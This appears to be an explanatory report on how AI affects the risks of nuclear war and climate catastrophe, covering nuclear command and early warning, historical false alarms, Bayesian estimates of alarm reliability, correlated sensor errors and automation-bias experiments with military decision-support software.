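# How AI affects the risks of nuclear war and climate catastrophe

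## How AI can be linked to nuclear war and climate catastrophe

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work that once needed human judgement, such as recognising an object in a picture, drafting an assessment or planning a series of actions. It affects the risks of nuclear war and severe climate change mostly indirectly. Armed forces use it, or are considering it, to warn of attacks, advise commanders and search for an enemy's hidden weapons. Governments compete to have the most advanced AI. The data centres that run it use a great deal of electricity, some of which comes from burning coal and gas. AI can also reduce these risks, for example by catching an error in a warning system or cutting the amount of fuel burned to supply a power grid.

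A global catastrophe is an event that kills a large share of humanity or does comparable damage worldwide, though researchers set different thresholds. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) uses one million deaths across several regions of the world, within a few years at most. An earlier definition by Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković clearly included an event that killed ten million people and probably excluded one that killed ten thousand. A stolen bomb detonated in one city might not meet any of these definitions. A war that used much of the American and Russian arsenals would meet all of them, partly because soot from burning cities would cause nuclear winter, a period of cooling and crop failure.

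### How a nuclear war could start

*A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War* (Baum, de Neufville and Barrett) lists 14 scenarios. Four broader routes are enough to trace AI's influence: deliberate attack, inadvertent escalation, false alarm and unauthorised use.

In a deliberate attack, a government understands the situation correctly and chooses to fire. China and India have pledged not to use nuclear weapons first, though India makes an exception for major biological or chemical attacks. The United States has never made such a pledge. IDA, a research institute that works for the US government, gives three reasons why a president might want to fire promptly: to restore deterrence after an enemy's nuclear strike, to reduce the enemy's nuclear forces before the enemy uses them, and to use American weapons before the enemy destroys them or the means of commanding them. Attacking an enemy's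 nuclear forces rather than its cities is called counterforce.

Inadvertent escalation is escalation toward nuclear use that neither side intended. *Nuclear Risk Reduction* (Wan, 2019) gives an example from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. The US Navy set off depth charges to signal Soviet submarines to surface, not knowing that they carried nuclear torpedoes. Some crews thought they were under attack, and one captain ordered an officer to ready the nuclear torpedo on board. By some accounts, he could not reach Moscow and held fire only after consulting his officers. Shared equipment can also lead to inadvertent escalation. *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* (Saltini, Mishra and Reiner, 2025) notes that most American nuclear command systems also serve conventional forces, so a strike on them meant to disrupt conventional operations could look like the start of a nuclear war.

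In a false alarm, a government wrongly believes it is under attack and launches what it thinks is a counterattack. Weather, a faulty computer chip and a misplaced training tape have all set off false warnings. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, 2013) uses "inadvertent" only for this route. This can confuse readers who know the term "inadvertent escalation" from other authors, because that kind of escalation grows out of an existing conflict or crisis, and a false alarm can start a war without one.

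Unauthorised use means that someone fires a nuclear weapon without the state's approval, such as a rogue officer, a faction in a coup or a terrorist group with a stolen weapon. During the attempted coup of August 1991, eight Soviet officials cut Mikhail Gorbachev's communications, and for about 72 hours the Soviet Union had no civilian control over its nuclear arsenal. Barrett and colleagues group unauthorised use with pure accidents, in which a safeguard fails and a weapon goes off without anyone's order.

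The routes overlap. Historians dispute whether the submarine captain of 1962 needed Moscow's permission to launch his torpedo. If he did, launching without it would have been both an unauthorised use and part of an inadvertent escalation.

### From sensor to launch order

Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the set of people, procedures, sensors and networks that warn of attack, inform leaders and carry launch orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) estimates that the American version has about 250 separate systems. It must meet what *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) calls the "always/never" requirement: the weapons must always work when the president orders their use, and never otherwise. These aims conflict because extra checks help prevent use without an order but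 take time that may be needed to carry out a real one.

The American chain is the best documented one, and it runs as follows.

1. **Detection.** Infrared satellites pick up the heat of a missile's exhaust within minutes of lift-off. Radars in Alaska, California, Massachusetts, Britain and Greenland then track the missile in mid-flight.
2. **Assessment.** A first signal from one kind of sensor leads the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) to convene a Missile Display Conference, where operators try to explain it. In the late 1970s and early 1980s that happened between 43 and 255 times a year. If a second kind of sensor confirms the signal, NORAD calls a Threat Assessment Conference. Engineers call this two-sensor rule dual phenomenology: infrared and radar rest on different physics, so one fault is unlikely to fool both.
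3. **Decision.** If NORAD has high confidence in the threat, a Missile Attack Conference brings in the president, who hears the assessment and the options. The president alone decides. Neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, though officers may question its legality.
4. **Order.** The president proves his identity with a code, and the Pentagon and Strategic Command, the headquarters for US nuclear forces, send an encrypted message to missile crews, bombers and submarines. The crews check that the message is genuine and launch.

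Missiles launched from Russian territory would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States, and missiles from submarines near the coast might take half that, according to the Congressional Research Service. Launching a response takes up part of that time. The launch sequence for the old Minuteman II missile took less than five minutes, according to the National Museum of the U.S. Air Force's *Launching Missiles*. A 1975 RAND report released by the National Security Archive (2019) allowed about seven minutes from the president's decision until the missiles reached high altitude. If a submarine attack took 15 minutes to arrive, those seven minutes would leave about eight to detect and assess the attack, brief the president and reach a decision.

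How much of the time belongs to the president is a matter of some disagreement. The Congressional Research Service cites analysts who give him less than ten minutes. Lewis, in *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, allows two or three at best, even against missiles with a 30-minute flight. In the *Appendix and Supplement* (2013) by Barrett, Baum and Hostetler, the estimates depend on where the missiles come from and on how much evidence the country demands before it starts the clock:

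| Apparent attack | Minutes to decide if two kinds of sensor must agree | Minutes to decide if one kind is enough |
|---|---|---|
| On the United States, land-based missiles | 15.25 (8 to 22.5) | 20.25 (15 to 25.5) |
| On the United States, submarine missiles | about 0 (0 to 2.5) | 3.25 (0 to 5.5) |
| On Russia, land-based missiles | 11 (2 to 20) | 16 (9 to 23) |
| On Russia, submarine missiles | about 0 (0 to 1) | about 0 (0 to 1) |

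The first number in each cell is the most likely value, and the brackets hold the range. These are model inputs taken from older studies, so the decimals don't indicate real precision. The higher figures probably exceed Lewis's because Barrett and colleagues start counting once the sensors have produced enough evidence, while Lewis first subtracts the time people need to work out whether the alarm is real. On any of these estimates, a leader who wants to fire before a submarine's missiles land has almost no time to think.

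Launch on warning means firing after sensors detect an attack but before the warheads arrive. Some specialists use that term only for launches based on one kind of sensor, and call launches based on two kinds "launch under attack." Relying on one kind of sensor gains about five minutes against land-based missiles, as the last two columns of the table show, but raises the chance of acting on a false alarm.

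During a crisis, it takes less sensor evidence to conclude with high confidence that an attack is under way. Barrett and colleagues quote the former launch officer Bruce Blair, who found that NORAD in effect gave equal weight to infrared, radar and strategic intelligence, and that any two of these justified high confidence. If intelligence already points to war, a false reading from one sensor is enough. NORAD even had reason to count the unexplained loss of a sensor as a sign of attack, since saboteurs might have caused it. Tension between states therefore makes technical errors more dangerous, as well as making a deliberate attack more likely. Anything that influences the intelligence assessment, including AI, can also matter as much as what appears on radar.

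Critics of prompt launch want to remove or limit the option because it can pressure a president into retaliating in haste. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) called for changes to prevent this. Defenders reply that the president can always wait, that even in today's security climate he and his advisers would be unlikely to mistake an ambiguous warning for an all-out attack, and that having both a prompt and a delayed option strengthens deterrence. This reply is fairly convincing in calm periods but weaker in a crisis, when an attack is believable and less evidence would convince leaders that one is under way.

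Other countries have different nuclear command systems. Saltini and colleagues report that China's is simpler, with less Cold War equipment to replace, and that India and Pakistan place the decision to use nuclear weapons with a collective authority under the prime minister. The time available for a decision in the United States does not apply to these countries, and neighbours with short missile flight times may have less.

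### Why a leader might wait, or not

The pressure to launch on warning depends on how much of its nuclear arsenal a country expects to survive an attack. A second strike is nuclear retaliation by the forces that survive the enemy's first attack. The United States spreads its weapons over land-based missiles, bombers and submarines so that it can carry out a second strike. The enemy knows where the missile silos are, but submarines at sea are much harder to find, so a president who trusts them to survive can wait out an attack, or an apparent attack, before retaliating.

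Crisis stability means that neither side would gain by striking first during a crisis. Secure second-strike forces support it because a first strike would not prevent retaliation. Effective counterforce weapons undermine it, even if their owner has no plan to use them. The other side has to consider that its missiles might be destroyed within half an hour, so it may disperse them, give junior commanders launch authority or fire early. Each of these steps looks threatening to its opponent. Tools that only locate weapons, and have no role in controlling or launching them, are therefore relevant to the risk of nuclear war.

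### How emissions become warming

Climate change works by accumulation. Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and cleared forests stays in the air long enough that the total ever emitted matters far more than the year of emission, and warming rises roughly in proportion to that total. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, gave a central figure in its 2021 report of about 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63 °C. Written out, with *E* for emissions in billions of tonnes:

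warming in °C ≈ 0.45 × *E* / 1,000

One billion extra tonnes thus adds about 0.00045 °C, and ten billion about 0.0045 °C. At the upper end of the range, the same emissions cause more than twice as much warming as at the lower end. The relation also leaves out methane and other greenhouse gases, and the particles from smoke and exhaust that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight.

AI's direct effect on the climate is the greenhouse gas emissions it adds minus those it helps avoid. Climate change has no counterpart to a mistaken nuclear launch, where a single error could start the catastrophe. Analysts argue over how likely a nuclear war is to happen at all, whereas some further warming is certain. The argument there is over how much warming will occur and how likely it is to pass a level at which harvests fail, coasts flood or governments collapse on a catastrophic scale.

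### Four kinds of link, and a way to measure them

Researchers usually study AI, nuclear war and climate change separately. CSER, a research centre in Cambridge, argues that this misses how hazards interact and how small shocks cascade. But "interact" can mean several things, and claims about AI and catastrophe are easier to check once it is clear which of the following meanings applies.

- **AI changes a hazard's probability.** Software that merges satellite and radar data could expose a false alarm sooner, and make a mistaken launch less likely.
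- **AI changes a hazard's severity.** A data centre that runs on gas adds carbon dioxide to the total, and the planet ends up slightly warmer.
- **A common cause drives both.** Rivalry between two great powers can lead them to build more warheads and to hurry AI into their armed forces. The nuclear danger and the use of AI would then rise together even if AI had no effect on the danger.
- **A hazard changes how AI is developed.** A nuclear war that destroyed the main chip factories would set AI back by years.

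The common-cause case, in which a third factor affects both AI and the risk, is the most likely to mislead because it looks like the first case, in which AI itself changes the risk. Telling them apart requires identifying a mechanism, such as a step between sensor and launch order that goes differently because of AI.

A risk factor is something that changes the probability or severity of a catastrophe without being one itself. For probability, the arithmetic is

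*p′* = *m* × *p*

where *p* is the probability of the catastrophe over some period without the factor, *p′* is the probability with it, and *m* is the multiplier. An *m* above 1 compounds the risk and an *m* below 1 mitigates it. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year. A factor with *m* = 1.2 raises it to 1.2%, and one with *m* = 0.8 lowers it to 0.8%. If the starting chance were 0.1%, the same *m* of 1.2 would add only 0.02 percentage points, so a multiplier without a baseline tells a reader little about the absolute danger. Severity can have a multiplier of its own, and expected harm changes by the product of the two.

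Most uses of AI would touch only one route to war, and that dilutes their effect. If a route accounts for a share *s* of the total probability, and AI multiplies the risk on that route by *r*, then for small probabilities the overall multiplier is

*m* = 1 + *s* × (*r* − 1)

Doubling the risk on a route that makes up a tenth of the total gives *m* = 1.1, while halving it on a route that makes up half of the total gives *m* = 0.75. Two people who agree on how a piece of software affects false alarms can therefore still disagree about how much it changes the risk of nuclear war, because they disagree about how much of that risk comes from false alarms. No two nuclear-armed states have fought a nuclear war, so nobody can estimate *m* or *s* from past outcomes, and most of the evidence is about *r*.

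### Which AI

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025), by a retired US Air Force general, treats three kinds of AI system as separate problems. Narrow classifiers sort inputs into categories, such as missile plumes and sunlit clouds, or launchers and lorries. The image-recognition software of the Pentagon's Project Maven is one example. Language models are trained on text and can answer questions, reason in words and act through software tools. They could influence a nuclear decision through a written assessment whose readers do not know that a model helped to draft it. Autonomous agents, often built on language models, carry out long series of steps across computer networks with little supervision. Shanahan expects that enforcing limits on what these agents may do will be much harder than giving them a task.

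Experts disagree about how far AI has entered nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into these systems, whereas Saltini and colleagues had judged in July 2025 that this work was highly likely to be under way already. Some of their evidence is weak, because it concerns research partnerships between AI companies and the American weapons laboratories, which are far removed from launch control. But they also cite General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, who called AI "central" to the modernisation of NC3 while insisting that humans would keep the final decision. His statement is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's claim. There is less dispute about AI's indirect influence, since Shanahan also considers it almost certain that AI will enter the intelligence,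 surveillance and conventional systems that feed the nuclear ones.

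## AI in early warning of nuclear attack

Early warning systems use satellites, radars and analysis centres to detect and assess a missile attack, and computers have done part of this work since the 1950s. *On the Precipice* (Hays, 2026) traces the American systems from SAGE, a network that tracked bombers by radar, through radars whose software filtered cluttered echoes, to the satellites of the 1970s, which automatically separated missile exhaust from its background. Engineers wrote the rules for all of these systems. Machine-learning software instead derives its rules from examples, which tends to make it better at handling messy signals but harder to check.

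### What machine learning would do

A bright spot detected by an infrared satellite could be a missile's exhaust, a wildfire, a gas flare or sunlight on a cloud. To tell these apart, engineers can write rules about brightness, duration and movement, or train a program on thousands of labelled recordings, adjusting its internal numbers until its outputs match the labels. The trained program gives each new signal a score, and somebody has to choose the score at which the system raises an alarm. Lowering this threshold catches more missiles but produces more false alarms. Rule-based systems have thresholds too. Saltini and colleagues give a strong heat signature and a ballistic path as examples of what triggers an alert today.

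AI can also combine data from different sensors, which is called fusion. For example, if a satellite detects a flash and a radar detects a moving object some minutes later, the software works out whether the object's path leads back to the flash. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) describes a NORAD program called Pathfinder that merges data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors. The data used to be in separate systems, so operators could not see it all together.

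Software could also look for signs that a country is preparing a nuclear attack. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations* (McDonnell, Chesnut et al., 2023) lists new construction, odd vehicle movements around nuclear sites and the sudden dispersal of key personnel as examples. It also notes that at the start of the Cuban Missile Crisis, at least 36 hours passed between the flight that photographed Soviet forces in Cuba and analysts alerting senior officials. Faster analysis could save many hours at this stage, but minutes at best once missiles are in the air. Evidence from before a launch is also more ambiguous, because armed forces disperse for exercises and out of fear as well as to attack.

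### What is in use and what is guesswork

McDonnell and colleagues searched public sources in English, Russian and Mandarin up to 2022 and assigned probabilities to most of their findings. The table combines those on early warning with later American evidence from Hays.

| Country | Reported in use | Planned or under study | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Rule-based software that fuses data from several sensors and command centres | Machine learning to identify missiles and to rule out space debris and solar reflections | Machine learning or language models in the nuclear attack assessment itself |
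| Russia | AI-assisted modelling of the military and political situation at the national defence centre (95–99% likely) | AI in upgraded missile-warning radars (80–95% likely) | AI in the part of that centre that controls nuclear forces |
| China | Nothing found | Nothing found | Some pursuit of AI for early warning (45–55% likely) |

The quality of the evidence varies a lot. The American entry for software in use is based partly on one researcher's 2014 visit to a warning radar on Cape Cod, and the Russian entries are based on news reports. For China, McDonnell and colleagues found no credible Chinese source that described such a project. They put the odds at even because of China's general enthusiasm for military AI, Chinese writers' interest in American spending on warning, and China's own complaints about weak detection, so the estimate mostly reflects how little is known.

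More recent American evidence changes little. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025) summarises a February 2025 workshop of 30 specialists. They agreed that older, rule-based AI already worked in early warning and signal processing, and thought the United States was probably exploring machine learning. They could not tell whether it was considering generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. Much of the existing equipment was too old to run modern AI. In March 2025, US Strategic Command told Congress that it would use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", but that statement doesn't specify which systems it meant.

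Part of the dispute over whether AI has entered nuclear command is about what counts as AI. Programs that follow fixed rules have been used there for decades, but there is little public evidence that nuclear warning uses systems that learn from data.

### Four false alarms

In November 1979, screens at NORAD and other American command posts showed a large Soviet missile attack because someone had let data from a training scenario into the live warning system. Fighters and the president's emergency command plane took off, though the president was not aboard. Officers checked with the satellite and radar stations, which had detected nothing, and ended the alert within minutes.

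A machine-learning classifier reading the same data could easily have made the false alarm worse. The exercise scenario imitated a Soviet attack, and since nobody has recordings of a real one, engineers would have to train the classifier on imitations as well. The scenario might have matched the training data almost perfectly. A program that compared the screens with the raw sensor readings would have helped, but ordinary software can do that without machine learning.

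In June 1980, a faulty chip in a communications computer put the digit 2 where zeros belonged in messages that reported the number of incoming missiles. Bomber crews started their engines. Officers concluded that the warning was false because the numbers kept changing, the displays differed between command posts, and the sensor stations reported no missiles. AI at the sensors would have made no difference, because the error arose after the data had left them. Software trained to detect unusual messages might have caught the error, but a routine check for transmission errors would have caught it without AI.

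In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported one missile launch from the United States, then four more. The cause was sunlight reflecting off high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a malfunction. He later explained that a real first strike would have involved far more than five missiles, that he distrusted the new system, and that ground radar had not confirmed the launches.

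Petrov's false alarm is the best case for AI, since trained classifiers do well at tasks like telling sunlit clouds from missile exhaust. But the training data must include that kind of cloud at that angle to the sun, and a newly deployed satellite would have supplied few examples. Petrov also reasoned that a real first strike would involve more than five missiles, a judgment that came from outside the sensor data. A classifier that scored each flash separately could have been confident that all five were missiles.

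In January 1995, Russian radar operators detected a rocket rising from the Norwegian coast that resembled an American submarine missile. It was a research rocket for studying the northern lights. Norway had notified Moscow of the launch in advance, but the radar crews had not received the notice. The alert reached President Boris Yeltsin's nuclear briefcase and ended once the rocket was clearly heading away from Russia. Specialists still disagree about how dangerous the episode was.

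Better recognition would have correctly confirmed that a large multi-stage rocket was climbing. Faster trajectory estimates could have shortened the scare by a minute or two. A tool that matched radar tracks against launch notices would have helped most, but only if someone had entered the notice.

AI might have prevented the 1983 false alarm and shortened the 1995 one, but it would have done little in 1980 and might have reinforced the error in 1979. Four cases are too few to estimate how often AI would help or harm. In each case, though, people ended the alarm using information that the original fault had not affected, such as a phone call to a radar station or a general idea of how a superpower would start a war.

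### How far to believe an alarm

Real attacks are so rare that even an excellent warning system produces mostly false alarms. Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, shows by how much. Let *p* be the chance that an attack begins in a given hour, *d* the chance that the system detects it, and *f* the chance of a false alarm in an hour without an attack. Then

chance that an alarm is real = *d* × *p* / (*d* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

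Suppose, purely for illustration, that *p* is 1 in 10 million, *d* is 99% and *f* is 1 in 100,000, or about one false alarm every 11 years. Over ten billion such hours, the system would detect 990 of 1,000 attacks and raise about 100,000 false alarms. About 1% of its alarms would be real.

Now suppose AI cuts false alarms tenfold and detects just as many attacks. The table gives the chance that an alarm is real at three assumed levels of tension.

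| Assumed hourly chance of attack | False alarm chance of 1 in 100,000 an hour | False alarm chance of 1 in 1,000,000 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Calm: 1 in 10 million | 1% | 9% |
| Tension: 1 in 100,000 | 50% | 91% |
| Crisis: 1 in 10,000 | 91% | 99% |

With the tenfold improvement, an alarm in calm times is still about ten times as likely to be false as real. In a crisis, an alarm from the original system is 91% likely to be real. Moving from calm to crisis changes that probability far more than the better software does, which is why NORAD requires less sensor evidence when intelligence points to war.

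The row for moderate tension shows how a better system could do harm. Imagine a leader who would launch only if at least 90% sure. With the original system he stops at 50% and waits, so false alarms pass without a war. With the improved one he reaches 91% and fires. False alarms have become ten times rarer, but those that remain are now deadly. In the crisis row he would fire either way, and there the improvement prevents nine mistaken launches in ten. The net effect depends on how much time nuclear states spend at each level of tension and on how sure their leaders want to be, neither of which anyone knows well. (No president is likely to calculate a percentage, of course, but people do give more credit to a source that is seldom wrong.)

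### Why a second sensor may add less than it seems

The usual protection against all this is to require two kinds of sensor to agree. Assume that a radar has the same error rates as the satellite and that the state acts only if both raise an alarm in the same hour. If their errors are independent, the chance of a double false alarm is

1/100,000 × 1/100,000 = 1 in 10 billion an hour

and even in calm times a double alarm is real 99.9% of the time. But if a share *c* of each sensor's false alarms comes from a cause that affects both, the chance is roughly

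*c* × *f* + *f*²

and the first term soon dwarfs the second. With *c* at only 1%, double false alarms become about a thousand times more common than under independence, and a double alarm in calm times is real about 49% of the time. At 10%, the figure is 9%. At 100%, it is 1%, and the second sensor has added nothing.

Infrared and radar sensors share few errors, but AI that processes their data can introduce the same error into both readings. This can happen if one flawed model processes both data streams before an officer sees them, or if two models share a flaw, for instance because engineers trained them on the same simulated attacks. The officer would then see the two sensors agree because of a single flaw.

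Shaw, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Nuclear Security Implications of AI and Emerging Technologies*, propose a "multi-model rule", under which several distinct models would vote on whether an attack is under way. This would catch errors peculiar to one model but could miss errors that the models share. Three models trained on the same simulator, for example, might all misread the same cloud. Making the models distinct enough would probably require separate training data and teams, as well as tests of how often the models fail together and how often each fails alone.

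Errors can also spread from one model to the next. McDonnell and colleagues describe a program that monitors an adversary's forces and gives too much weight to a routine fluctuation. If its output feeds another program that compiles strategic warning, leaders receive noise presented as a finding. Where intelligence counts as one of the two sources needed for high confidence, as it did at NORAD, this error and a single faulty sensor could together meet the requirement.

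A simple precaution is to let officers see the separate feeds as well as the fused picture. In 1979 and 1980, people could telephone the stations and ask what the sensors had detected. A common picture like Pathfinder's is convenient, but its convenience would not justify making such checks harder.

### Learning from attacks that never happened

Nobody has ever recorded a large nuclear missile attack. Shaw and colleagues, who interviewed 32 specialists, conclude that developers would need synthetic data, or artificial records of events that have not occurred. One specialist urged great care in creating and validating them. Missile tests and space launches provide real data on single rockets, but data on hundreds launched together, with decoys and jamming, must be based on assumptions about how the enemy would attack. McDonnell and colleagues add that crises are nearly as scarce as wars, so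 most real data describe peacetime. The same troop movement can be part of an exercise or preparation for war.

The same shortage limits testing. By a standard rule of thumb, *n* hours without a false alarm show with 95% confidence that the hourly rate is no higher than 3/*n*. Establishing the rate of 1 in 100,000 assumed above would therefore take 300,000 hours without a false alarm, or 34 years, and establishing 1 in a million would take 342 years. Developers can shorten this by running a model on archived recordings, but only for sensors that have long archives. Showing a detection rate of at least 99% with the same confidence would take about 300 attacks without a miss, all of them simulated. Any claim that AI has cut false alarms tenfold therefore deserves some suspicion, even if the model does well on its test data.

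A model can also fail on inputs unlike those it was trained on, often with no drop in its confidence score. Shaw and colleagues note that drones and hypersonic missiles could change what an attack on nuclear forces looks like. In June 2025, Ukraine struck five Russian airbases with drones launched from trucks parked nearby and reportedly hit nuclear-capable bombers. Software trained on ballistic missiles would have missed the raid, while software built to detect any threat to the nuclear force might have treated it as the start of a much larger attack.

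An AI warning system may also lose some of its inputs during a war. McDonnell and colleagues imagine a headquarters that loses contact with several of its warning sensors, which could mean a technical fault or an attack. NORAD's own staff had reason to treat such a loss as a likely attack, but a model that did the same might flag every outage this way.

### Deception and unexplained scores

An adversary might try to fool the sensors with decoys and false heat sources, corrupt the data from which a model learns, or break into the warning network itself. The RAND researcher Edward Geist, whom Shaw and colleagues cite, expects AI to make false data easier to plant than to detect. A nuclear state gains little by convincing its enemy that an attack has begun, since the enemy may fire back. A third party that wanted two others to fight would have a reason to do so, and the analyst Mark Fitzpatrick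 has sketched such a scenario. A state planning a real attack would instead want its missiles to look like something harmless, and it would gain more by imitating sunlit clouds or research rockets as models got better at dismissing them.

Opacity makes all of these problems harder to notice. A rule-based system can report that an object was too bright for too long, but a large neural network gives a score, and even its designers may struggle to explain why it was 97% and not 40%. Mishra and Reiner write that security planners have historically preferred nuclear systems whose reasoning they could follow and verify. An officer with a few minutes to decide has little use for a score he cannot question, but he may accept it anyway because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily.

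Specialists disagree about how risky AI is in early warning. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop considered it a lower-stakes use as long as rule-based AI only merged data streams, but they were more worried about generative models. The Federation's policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* places AI in early warning among the uses with significantly higher stakes, because the judgements are urgent and an error could be catastrophic. It also warns that generative models can present invented content with confidence. These views are compatible if the danger depends mainly on the kind of AI and on whether people have time to check its output.

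### The case for better warning

None of this makes the existing system safe. People and rule-based computers produced all four of the false alarms above, and a state can't count on having someone with Petrov's judgement on duty. Advocates argue that AI could give leaders more reliable warning and more time, which would make them more likely to wait.

The argument about reliability is the stronger one. If AI cut mistaken launches from false alarms by 90%, and we assume such launches make up a fifth of the total risk of nuclear war, the total risk would fall by 18%. Few other software changes could reduce the risk as much. Jaganath Sankaran, one of the analysts whom McDonnell and colleagues review, suggests a more specific use, a system that would present the evidence that no launch is happening when everyone in the room fears that one is. Such a system could have given Petrov's superiors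 his reasons for doubting the alarm even if another officer had been on duty.

It is less certain that AI would give leaders more time to decide. McDonnell and colleagues estimate that forces take 5 to 15 minutes to carry out orders once they receive them, and suggest that faster communications and checks could give the president some of that time to decide. Quicker sensor analysis would add a little more. But missiles launched from submarines close to the coast would arrive so soon that the estimated time for a decision is already about zero, and saving a minute of analysis may not allow real deliberation. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists workshop also feared that rapid AI analysis would encourage leaders to decide sooner and so speed up the conflict. They noted that states could gain decision time in other ways, including changes of doctrine, and that nobody had compared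 the risks of the different approaches.

Whether better warning makes a state more willing to wait also depends on where it sets the alarm threshold. A country that is confident its submarines would survive can set the threshold high and accept a greater chance of missing the first minutes of an attack, while one that expects to lose its missiles on the ground has reason to set it low. With the same classifier, the second country would get more false alarms and have less time to examine each one.

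## AI advice and human control of nuclear launch

By the time a president joins a conference about a possible attack, officers and their software have turned the radar tracks into an assessment and a short list of options. Several nuclear-armed states have promised that a human will always make the launch decision, but most of these promises do not cover the software used to prepare the assessment and options.

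### How software can shape a human decision

Decision-support software summarises information, assesses a situation or proposes options for a human who decides. It can influence a launch decision without anyone breaking a rule. Suppose 5,000 reports reach a headquarters during one hour of a crisis, and a program picks 20 for the president's briefing. If it favours reports that fit an attack, such as bombers leaving one base, the president may never learn that the other bases are quiet, and could be misled even if every report he reads is true.

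The choice and order of options matter too. A program might rank a strike on missile silos first because it scores well on damage prevented, and leave out a phone call to the other leader because its designers gave it no way to score one. A clock beside an option ("available for 4 more minutes") adds pressure to fire, as does a confidence figure such as 91%, which looks like a measurement even if it comes from simulated attacks. Researchers have separately used simulations to test what language models recommend in a nuclear crisis.

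Conventional forces already use such software, and their experience gives some idea of how it affects the pace of war. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, which grew out of the Pentagon's Project Maven. With its help, 20 people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps matched the performance of a targeting cell of more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, American commanders reportedly received information in minutes that used to take hours or days. They seem to have used much of the saved time to attack faster, since they hit thousands of targets in a short period. Karim (2026), in *Experts Warn Against AI Risks, Rising Defense Budgets on Nuclear Weapons*, reports that speakers at a forum in late 2026 feared a similar speedup in nuclear crises, which could leave leaders less time to weigh their options and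 calm things down.

The comparison is imperfect because a targeting staff makes thousands of decisions, while a president may make only one, and the missiles' flight time limits how long the president has to make it, regardless of the software. Faster advice would probably matter more in the preceding days, when commanders decide whether to disperse their missiles and whether to bomb a radar that also serves the enemy's nuclear forces.

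### How often people follow wrong advice

Automation bias can make people act on a machine's wrong output, or fail to act because the machine raised no alarm. Nobody has measured it in a real nuclear crisis, so the nearest evidence comes from experiments on simpler military tasks.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shapes of the wings and tail. After five practice rounds, they had 7 or 10 seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as either extensively tested or still in testing, and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

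Participants switched their answers in 23% of the rounds that gave them the chance. After advice from the AI, the estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background in AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in the technology. Harder rounds raised switching after AI advice by 3.5 percentage points, about twice the effect of describing the AI as extensively tested (1.7 points). These figures include people who sensibly accepted correct advice, so they measure how much people relied on the AI, not how often it misled them.

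A later experiment, in May 2025, came closer to measuring error. Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with the 702 people in the earlier sample who had attended university and were 25 or younger. They analysed only the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture. When the AI was wrong, the estimated chance of switching to its answer was 8.3% for cadets (95% confidence interval 4.4 to 12.1%) and 18.2% for the civilians (15.0 to 21.3%). The paper's headline figures, 3.9% and 9.0%, are lower because they are shares of all rounds with AI advice, including those where the advice was correct.

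Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of rounds, and conclude that people distrust good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. The 45% figure probably overstates the distrust, because it seems to include many rounds in which participants had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch. The totals, 516 rounds for cadets and 1,592 for civilians, are about what we would expect if the count included every easier round with AI advice.

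The cadets' lower error rate is encouraging, but their training may not be the cause. Cadets switched in 8.5% of rounds when their adviser was described as extensively tested and 4.6% when it was described as still in testing, while the civilians' rates barely differed. Trusting a well-tested adviser more is sensible if the description is accurate. But nobody can test a nuclear warning system on a real attack, and an officer who has learned to trust well-tested systems might believe a label that the evidence doesn't justify. According to a review that Kahn and colleagues cite, people also make more of these errors with automation that is constantly accurate than with automation of varying quality.

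Participants in these rounds could also look at the aircraft for themselves. If software gives wrong advice with probability *e*, and a human follows wrong advice with probability *b*, the error gets through with probability

*e* × *b*

If *b* is 8.3%, the human stops about 11 of every 12 errors. But *b* depends on what else the human knows, and it could approach 100% for a president whose information has all passed through the same program. A human decision-maker adds the most protection when they have evidence that the software did not select.

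### The Patriot accidents of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two friendly aircraft, a British Tornado in March and a US Navy F/A-18 in April, and killed three airmen. Horowitz and Kahn describe both accidents as a cascade of human and machine failures. An automated aid made an error, and the units usually relied on the automated settings.

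According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 inquiry into the Tornado, the Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and the equipment that should have identified it as friendly got no reply. The battery's crew believed they were the target and had about a minute to decide. Their training had focused much more on recognising threats than on recognising false alarms. A person decided to fire, but had almost nothing to check the classification against.

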